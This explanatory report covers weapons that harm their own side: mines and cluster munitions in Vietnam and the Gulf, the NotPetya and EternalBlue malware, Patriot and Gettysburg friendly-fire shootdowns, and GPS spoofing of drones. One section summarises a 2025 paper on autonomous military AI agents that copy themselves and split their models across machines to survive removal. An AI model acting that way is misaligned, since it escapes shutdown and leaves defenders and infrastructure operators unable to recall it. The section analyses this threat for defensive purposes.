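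Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Human Rights Watch attributes 33% of all US casualties in Vietnam to mines. In the US Army's medical figures for January 1965 to June 1970, mines and booby traps account for 11% of deaths and 15% of wounds. Classification may explain part of the gap. In 1969 the chief of the US Mine Warfare Center suspected that many mine victims were counted in a separate category for fragment wounds.

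The Marine Corps tried to cut off the supply of explosives for mines. Its booklet advised Marines not to call for more artillery fire than a mission needed, because every extra shell could become a mine. It also praised a scheme that paid villagers to hand in explosives. Children received 188 of the 259 payments made in one period.

Australian forces supplied the enemy with mines more directly. In 1967 their commander in Phuoc Tuy province, Brigadier Stuart Graham, had engineers lay a 10-kilometre barrier of mines to keep the Viet Cong from the villages. *Dangers of patrolling during the Vietnam War*, an Australian government history on the Anzac Portal, gives the planned number as about 20,000, many with devices meant to stop anyone lifting them. Australian and South Vietnamese troops were supposed to guard the barrier but guarded it poorly. The Viet Cong got through the fences, dug up mines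 and laid them again where Australians patrolled. Australian engineers began clearing the field in 1968 but made little progress until late 1969, when they built heavy rollers that an armoured vehicle could tow over the mines.

A conservative estimate in Honest History's *What wars do to soldiers* (2017) is that mines from this field killed 55 soldiers of the Australian-led task force and wounded about 250, around 10% of all Australian casualties in the war. The decision to lay the field caused fewer casualties than this, because the Viet Cong would have found explosives elsewhere, though perhaps not so many or so easily. Australian Army Research Centre's *The Minefield* notes that other minefields in the area held nearly as many mines of the same type, and that, according to the engineers' official history, mine casualties would have been high with or without the barrier.

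The 1991 Gulf War is a clearer case, because the weapons harmed the side that used them without anyone digging them up. The United States and its allies dropped bombs containing about 20 million submunitions, the small bomblets that a cluster bomb scatters, and reportedly fired over 30 million more from artillery, according to Human Rights Watch (2003). Many failed to explode, and coalition ground forces then advanced across them. *Military Operations* (2002), a study by GAO, the US congressional watchdog, counted 80 American casualties from these duds, including 22 deaths. Mines caused 81 casualties, none of which the services attributed to US mines, and ordinary friendly fire caused 59.

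These numbers are inexact because casualty reports used "mine" and "cluster munition" interchangeably, sometimes for the same explosion. The Department of Defense complained that a draft of the study confused unexploded ordnance with mines. An earlier GAO report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), put deaths from US submunitions at 25 or more.

The two reports also give different impressions of who was to blame. In the earlier one, the Army attributed 16 of the deaths to improper handling, and some soldiers had collected duds as souvenirs. But GAO found that the Army had warned soldiers about duds without training them to recognise one. The 2002 study attributed only 16 of 177 casualties from mines and duds to unauthorised handling. Another 64 people were doing their assigned work, and nobody knows what the remaining 97 were doing. The Pentagon blamed poor training for the deaths of seven engineers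 who were clearing duds from an Iraqi airfield, and whether those deaths count as improper handling is a matter of judgment.

Some US commanders in the Gulf avoided laying mines on ground their troops might have to cross, as the argument from self-interest predicts. US forces took 2.2 million mines there and used about 118,000, and GAO found no evidence that these had harmed or even slowed the enemy. The coalition showed no such restraint with cluster munitions, although unexploded bomblets in effect form an unmapped minefield. Bomblets are supposed to explode at once, so commanders probably found it easier to forget that many would still be lying there when the infantry arrived. Designers have since looked to self-destruct timers for both mines and bomblets.

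### NotPetya and EternalBlue

Malicious software can spread farther and faster than any of these weapons. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that made a computer's data unreadable and then searched for other computers to infect. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes.

The attack targeted Ukraine through that entry point, but NotPetya spread abroad over the internal networks of international companies with offices in the country. The Danish shipping company Maersk, the US drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

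Some of the damage was in Russia. The state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz both reported infections, though Rosneft said it kept producing oil by switching to a backup system. Russia seems to have suffered much less than Ukraine. Its government may have considered the blowback acceptable, or its officers may not have thought about it.

NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, spread partly through EternalBlue, a method of exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue that April. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, also used EternalBlue and disrupted British hospitals.

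A Viet Cong fighter could use a mine dug up from an Australian minefield only once, but after EternalBlue leaked, anyone could copy it without limit and the NSA could not get it back. Two hostile governments used it within three months of the leak, and the victims included American companies and the health service of a close ally.

### AI agents that copy themselves

NotPetya followed fixed instructions. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider a successor that could plan. Their military AI cyber agent is a fully autonomous AI agent built for cyber operations. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

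1. A physical weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the damage resembles an industrial accident. Software needs neither.
2. States will probably build cyber agents to attack power, water and fuel supplies, because a threat to these is a good way to coerce an opponent. Smaller powers might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their government.
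3. Competition will push states to field these agents before testing them fully.
4. An agent may copy itself to other networks, either because its designers built it to or because it works out that copies help it complete its task.
5. The agent could also divide its model into pieces and store each piece on several machines, so that the rest could replace any that defenders removed. Defenders could then never be certain that they had found everything.

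The fourth step is the crucial one, because without copying, an agent in one data centre is as easy to switch off as any other program. How hard a copying agent would be to recall depends on how fast it copies itself. Suppose each copy makes R new ones in a cycle and then stops, as a patient infects others and then recovers. If defenders remove a fraction f of the copies in every cycle, before those copies can multiply, then N copies become R(1 − f)N. The number shrinks only if R(1 − f) is below 1, which means

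f > 1 − 1/R.

When R is 2, defenders have to remove more than half of the copies in each cycle. When R is 5, they have to remove more than 80%. Starting from 1,000 copies with R at 2, the outcome is very sensitive to f:

| Removed per cycle | Copies after 5 cycles | Copies after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,488 | 6,192 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 328 | 107 |
| 90% | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

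This is optimistic for software, because a program normally keeps running after it copies itself. Each surviving copy then becomes R + 1 copies, so the threshold rises to R/(R + 1), or two-thirds when R is 2.

Defenders also have to remove copies as fast as the program makes them. If the number of copies doubles every hour and defenders clean up once a day, that number grows about 17-million-fold between clean-ups. Removing 99.9999% of copies each day would not stop the growth, although in practice the program would run out of machines to infect first. Defenders also cannot stop early, because a single surviving copy that doubles every cycle becomes more than 1,000 in ten cycles. Dubber and Lazar are therefore right that ending an outbreak means finding every copy, but stopping its growth takes much less.

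Fixing machines in advance reduces the share of copies that must be removed. If a fraction p of machines already have the fix, the condition becomes R(1 − p)(1 − f) < 1. With R at 2, fixing 30% of machines in advance and removing 30% of the copies in each cycle is just enough, though neither would be enough alone. Mines don't multiply, so clearing them always reduces their number, however slowly the work goes.

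One of the three objections Dubber and Lazar answer is that autonomous agents are too fragile to survive without supervision, because they mishandle unusual inputs and an enemy will supply misleading ones. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, since traffic follows published formats, and that WannaCry and NotPetya together did over $14 billion of damage with no ability to adapt. But the two worms are better evidence that crude software can do great harm quickly than that a complicated agent can survive for months. Dubber and Lazar also considered autonomous decision-making in the final stage of an attack to be the weakest link. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025, so the fragility objection is weaker now.

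Another objection is that AI models are so large that copying them would be noticed. The reply is that thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced companies before anyone noticed, and that an agent could limit full installation to machines with spare computing power. This is convincing about copying the model but less so about running it afterwards, because a large model has to keep using somebody's processors and electricity. The paper acknowledges that a model spread over distant machines would be slow, and that this would limit its stealth. The trade-off between stealth and spread helps defenders somewhat, because an agent that copies itself rarely to avoid notice has a low R, and defenders then need to find a smaller share of its copies.

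The last objection is that states could ban such agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because code leaks, as EternalBlue did, and because showing inspectors the software flaws a state exploits would make those flaws useless. They would rather keep the agents from spreading to other groups, develop AI defences, and prepare power and water companies to run by hand with their networks separated. Manual controls would limit the harm if an agent escaped, but would not make an escape less likely.

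## Automated weapons that fire on friendly forces by mistake

An air defence system is supposed to tell friends from enemies before it fires, unlike gas or mines, which harm anyone within reach. It therefore endangers its own side mainly when it mistakes a friend for an enemy.

### How a weapon sorts friend from enemy

The sorting usually takes four stages. First, a sensor, most often a radar, detects and follows an object. A computer joins successive readings into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and direction. The track can be inaccurate, and radars working close together can interfere with each other and produce a track for an object that doesn't exist.

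Next, the system sends the object a coded radio signal. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that replies automatically, in a code meant to stop an enemy from faking the answer. Engineers call this identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is poor evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder fails to reply just as a missile would.

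The third stage is a classification rule. Software compares the track, and the reply or lack of one, with the known characteristics of each kind of threat. A broader rule catches more unfamiliar missiles but also classifies more friendly aircraft as threats.

Finally, an operator checks the result against flight plans and reports from other units, which the software may not have. On the Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, the computers display their results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees a missile icon therefore starts with the object already classified as a missile, and needs time and outside information to question that classification.

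Crews can also misread a system that is working correctly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for rate of climb, so sailors had to calculate it themselves from successive altitude readings.

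### Three Patriot accidents in Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait, and a Patriot battery shot it down. Both crew members died. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and it shows trouble at three of the four stages:

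- The radar track was real, but the Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted IFF question. Its transponder had probably lost power, a failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.
- The classification rule covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fitted it.
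- The operators had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the air.

The crew saw a missile icon heading straight for them and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The software misidentified the aircraft, but people had written the broad rule, sent the battery into action without its radios and taught its crew to fire early.

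Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt, according to the US Army. A person rather than an automated system made this mistake, though the radar had prompted it. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them.

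The third accident followed an attempt to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes it in detail in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He explains that commanders wanted a chance to check again before anything was fired, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires at a threat unless an operator stops it, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

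On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track near Karbala, in central Iraq. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

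According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak confirmation because interference between the radars had produced the false track.

Automation was more to blame here than in the other two accidents. The software supplied a target that did not exist and launched a missile without anyone deciding to attack. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

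The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which the coalition made about 41,000 flights. The task force gave a rounded ratio of 4,000 flights per engagement, but the figure is closer to 4,600.

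When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by 4,000 to one, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the software detects every missile and wrongly flags only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. For each missile it detects, it also flags four friendly aircraft, so 80% of its alarms are false.

In general, if there are N friends for every enemy, the software flags a fraction r of the friends, and it detects a fraction d of the enemies, then

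share of alarms that are false = rN/(rN + d).

With d at 1, the share varies enormously with the number of friends:

| Friendly aircraft per missile | 1 in 1,000 flagged | 1 in 20,000 flagged | 1 in 400,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 17% | 1% |

The middle column is close to what happened. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. These were two of the 11 US engagements, or 18%. (Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.) The error rate per observation was even lower. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

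The table also shows why the same software can be trustworthy in one war but not another. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, almost every alarm is real, and a crew that hesitates may die. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited such an attack but were poorly suited to Iraq.

An independent second test helps a great deal. If one friendly aircraft in 100 flies like a missile and one transponder in ten fails, only one aircraft in 1,000 has both problems, assuming the two are unrelated. But repeating the same test adds little. The Tornado's transponder seems to have been dead for the whole flight, so repeated queries from the battery would probably have gone unanswered. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would in effect reduce N.

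Whether to fire at a doubtful alarm depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If a missile would kill 28 people and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, the earlier formula B/(B + C) gives a limit of 28/30, so firing would save lives on average even if 93% of alarms were false. If the average missile would kill only one person, the limit falls to 33%. Few missiles do as much harm as the one at Dhahran, and pilots will soon become reluctant to fly if their own side keeps shooting at them. A high share of false alarms makes a further check very valuable when there is time for one, but it does not by itself prove that a crew should hold fire.

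### Why the crews trusted the software

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines automation bias as unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People affected by it stop monitoring the system closely and tend to do whatever it recommends. Hawley's review began when the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre complained about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The general also asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

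Trust in Patriot's automatic mode had built up over decades. The mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because Scuds came in too fast for manual control. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

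Operational tests had shown that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not include warnings about it. Crews practised set routines and learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track everything else in the sky.

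Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says an officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley has a personal interest in that account, but the Defense Science Board independently found that crews had learned to trust the software and recommended giving them more control.

Giving operators more formal control may not be enough to prevent friendly fire. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But it hardly lengthened their training, and as of 2017 similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

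### Accidents with less automation

Some accidents that people associate with automated weapons had little to do with target recognition. In October 1944, the US submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. The torpedo could not tell one ship from another. Its automatic steering failed, and the crew could not correct its course or stop it.

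In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Journalists at first speculated about a software fault, but the military's inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part. If the inquiry was right, the case is better evidence about maintenance than about automated decisions.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Automation played a larger part in this incident, though not the main one. The ship was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, as had Link 16, the data network that US ships and aircraft use to share their positions.

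TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They mistook two jets returning to the carrier for threats, and within about a minute the ship had fired a missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

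Navy investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command a month later. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists the causes as poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship and a lack of cohesion in the group. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But the summary omits the faulty equipment, which failed to identify the jets as friendly before people decided to attack them. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on corrections to Aegis, the combat system on which many US warships rely.

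It is harder to assign blame for the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and says all six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as lost to friendly fire. SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* relays reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery. If those reports are right, a pilot chose the targets and automation probably mattered little.

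US aircraft have also fired on each other. On 4 December 2026 an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The military has not explained what part, if any, software played. Cases like these suggest that people who decide for themselves when to fire also make such mistakes at a rate well above zero.

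### How much harm a fault can do before someone stops it

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, each mistake may do more damage. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm done before a person steps in. It depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, its range and how long people take to intervene. Roughly, a weapon that fires k shots a minute and isn't stopped for t minutes fires k × t wrong shots, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition first.

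The Gettysburg fired two missiles in about a minute. Nearly five minutes then passed without a ceasefire order from the carrier group's watch officer, although someone had already radioed, "Stop shooting at us." At the same pace, a weapon choosing its own targets could have fired ten missiles in that time if it had found ten aircraft to shoot at. Scharre treats the human operator as a fail-safe who can limit the damage after a first mistake. The Gettysburg case supports this view only partly, because nobody stopped the second launch.

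Scharre illustrates the measure with several weapons that could all carry the same faulty radar-seeking software. The HARM, an anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that an operator has chosen. The Harpy, a single-use drone, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It therefore has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, but it can still hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could search for 8 to 24 hours and attack one friendly radar after another until it ran out of missiles.

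He also adds up the damage potential of every copy in use, because identical software contains identical faults. But a shared fault becomes a mass failure only if something triggers it everywhere at once. Eight F-22 fighters flying across the Pacific once lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line together. Other batteries used the same rule that misidentified the Tornado as a missile, but it led to deaths only when a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descended towards a crew that was ready to fire. Similarly, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault found after the Gettysburg accident was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers, but only one ship had shot down a jet. The worst triggers are therefore those that affect a whole fleet at once, such as a date, a software update or a signal from an enemy who has discovered the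 fault.

Soldiers also vary less than the earlier comparison of 1,000 soldiers with 1,000 drones implies. The Army had taught Patriot crews in general to engage early and trust the system, so the crews shared a fault of their own. Retraining a force to correct such a fault takes years.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents no matter how carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable over time, not because they were frequent. The systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure can set off the next before anyone can react.

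His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The backup system could not help because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown it was closed. Another valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

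Other scholars point to organisations that have run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call these high-reliability organisations and cite air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples. People in these organisations look hard for small errors and let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

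The two schools disagree partly about who should be in charge. As Ding explains, Perrow thought tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time to consult, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the problem. No organisation can fully do both at once. The high-reliability school replies that good organisations switch between the two as conditions change.

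The F/A-18 accident fits Perrow's theory well. Radars reported a missile that did not exist, and a precaution introduced after the Tornado's loss meant that an order to prepare acted as an order to fire. The Tornado accident fits less well, because IFF had performed badly in many exercises and testers already knew that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents, but he had predicted them in detail 11 years earlier, so they were inevitable only if nobody acted on his warning.

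High-reliability theory would attribute the failures to the crews' inexperience and their reliance on drills. Ding partly agrees, but doubts that even expert operators could have done much when they had a minute to decide and the screen showed the wrong classification. He blames the way the Army bought the software. The contractor, Raytheon, wrote it to specifications fixed in advance, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changes were slow and expensive. This process explains why known faults remained, which neither of the older theories explains well.

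Ding's main evidence that another method works comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software team that develops its programs with constant user feedback, fixed an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. But that was one 17-day operation, and the tool was software for scheduling aircraft, not a weapon.

The evidence for high reliability also applies only partly to combat. Ding notes that researchers mostly studied work such as routine flight operations, in which safety did not have to compete with fighting an enemy. The Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier, and proponents of the theory treat carrier flight decks as a model. On the same deployment the carrier collided with a merchant ship and lost two more jets in accidents. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that the group had trained together too little to be a high-reliability organisation.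 But if every accident disqualifies the organisation that had it, no accident can count as evidence against the theory.

Even if the theory is right, an army may not be able to follow its advice without changing how it manages people. High-reliability organisations depend on staff who know their system deeply, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

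## Taking over or misdirecting an uncrewed weapon by radio

The Patriot crews in Iraq made their mistakes without enemy interference. An enemy can also interfere with a weapon, usually by radio if the weapon is uncrewed, since radio works from a distance.

Most uncrewed weapons depend on radio in two ways. A command link carries the operator's orders to the weapon and usually brings video back. Satellite navigation, such as the US Global Positioning System (GPS), gives the weapon its position. Some weapons need only one. A small drone that an operator steers by video can fly without satellite navigation, while a long-range attack drone flying to fixed coordinates may have no command link. A 2011 report, apparently by the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and quoted by the News Tribune, called communications links a "primary target of the adversary".

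Interference can have three results, which news reports often lump together as hijacking:

- Loss of signal. A jammed weapon does whatever its designers programmed it to do in that case, such as land, circle, fly home or carry on.
- Misdirection. A spoofed weapon still follows its owner's orders, but in the wrong place.
- Takeover. The weapon accepts the enemy's commands, so the enemy can give it a new task.

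Very precise misdirection could have almost the same effect as a takeover. An attacker who controls the error in a drone's estimate of its own position could make it bomb a place other than the coordinates it was given.

### How a false signal moves a drone

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light:

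distance = speed of light × delay.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a false delay of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) shifts the measured distance by about 300 metres.

The receiver's own clock is too crude to measure such short delays, so the receiver solves for its clock error along with its three coordinates, which requires at least four satellites. If every signal arrives a microsecond late, the calculated clock error changes but the position stays the same. Spoofing is much harder than jamming because the signals must be wrong by different amounts that all fit the same false position.

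Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are so weak by the time they reach a drone. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from the drone is 1,000 times closer than a satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger.

### The Texas demonstrations

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, showed in June 2012 that spoofing works on a real drone. His team put a transmitter on a hilltop at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, about half a mile from an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type police use. The drone was hovering at 50 feet. False GPS signals indicated that it was rising, so its autopilot made it dive. About 10 feet from the ground, a safety pilot took manual control and stopped the fall. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’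 Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that GPS spoofing can commandeer a drone.

The following month, Humphreys told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that his team had hijacked the drone. In this report's terms, they had misdirected it, because the safety pilot's commands still reached the aircraft and saved it.

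The drone also carried an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Its receiver ran a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others, but the check didn't help because the false signals were all consistent with each other.

The test had important limits. The team supplied the drone, and the Department of Homeland Security had approved the attempt. The drone used civil GPS signals, which have no protection against forgery, whereas military GPS signals are encrypted. Humphreys said fine control of a captured drone requires an accurate, continuous estimate of its position and speed. This estimate is much harder to get for an enemy drone in flight than for one hovering at an agreed spot.

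In 2013 the team tried the same thing on a crewed ship. They were invited aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 213-foot yacht, and broadcast false signals from its upper deck about 30 miles off the Italian coast. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) reports that the navigation system showed the yacht drifting slightly off course, and each time the crew corrected for this, they steered further from their real course. The yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away, and no alarm sounded. Humphreys said that everyone could feel the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line.

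Human control did not protect the yacht, because the crew steering it relied on the same false position as the autopilot. But the transmitter was on board, close to the ship's antennas, so the test gives little evidence of how well an attacker could mislead a ship from another vessel or from the shore.

### The drone that came down in Iran

US controllers lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone, on 29 November 2011. In December, Iranian television showed it almost intact. Iran's military first said it had shot the drone down, but Iranian officials then credited their electronic warfare specialists with bringing it down.

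In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer gives the most detailed account of the alleged hijacking. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the command link, which forced the drone onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran, at a site its navigation system identified as its base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

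US officials blamed a malfunction for the loss of the drone in Iran. According to Dawn (2011), one of their main reasons was that the drone was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its link, so jamming alone should not have brought it down. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't rule out the engineer's account, which depends on the drone trying to fly home.

In the first days after the loss, Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that officials saw no evidence of hacking, but added that it was unclear how they would know. The CIA spent ten weeks reviewing the loss. Fox News reported that investigators suspected that one of the drone's three main data streams had carried bad information to its operator, who might then have landed it by mistake. They could not reproduce the fault. A congressional official familiar with the review still said firmly that the cause was technical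 and that Iran had not interfered.

The best objection to the Iranian account is that the drone probably used encrypted military GPS signals. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports that Humphreys and others found the claim incredible for this reason. Some aerospace engineers add that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors and uses GPS only as support. But a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that even combat-grade GPS was very susceptible to manipulation. Jamming can drown out an encrypted signal, and a drone designed to fall back on civil signals would then be open to spoofing, but no public evidence shows that the RQ-170 was designed this way.

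Iran may well have jammed the aircraft's link. Iran is much less likely to have guided the aircraft to a landing spot it chose, though nobody has disproved this. Either way, Iran gained the aircraft to study and did not use it to attack anyone.

### Russian drones over Ukraine

Russia's long-range Shahed drones, originally an Iranian design, mostly fly to coordinates set before launch, so Ukraine attacks their navigation. On 26 November 2024, Ukraine's air force reported that Russia had launched 188 drones overnight. Ukrainian forces shot down 76, and about 95 disappeared from radar, which the air force attributed largely to electronic warfare. Five flew on to Belarus, Russia's ally. Ukrainian officials also say Ukraine feeds some drones false positions to turn them back towards Russia or Belarus.

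These reports suggest that interference works on a large scale, but they are less reliable evidence than a controlled test. Ukraine has an interest in reporting success, and a drone that disappears from radar may have been spoofed, jammed or faulty. Russia also launches cheap decoys, some of which run out of fuel. The flights into Belarus are better documented, since Belarus has acknowledged shooting down drones that entered its airspace, but they don't establish that Ukraine chose where the stray drones went.

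### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states

Ukraine's drones have also strayed into countries that support it. In August 2025, a drone that was probably Ukrainian fell in a field in southern Estonia. Many more followed in 2026, when Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. In March, drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One struck the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, but nobody was hurt and the plant kept running.

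The political damage was greater. In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia and set off a dispute within the governing coalition. The prime minister announced her resignation on 14 May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

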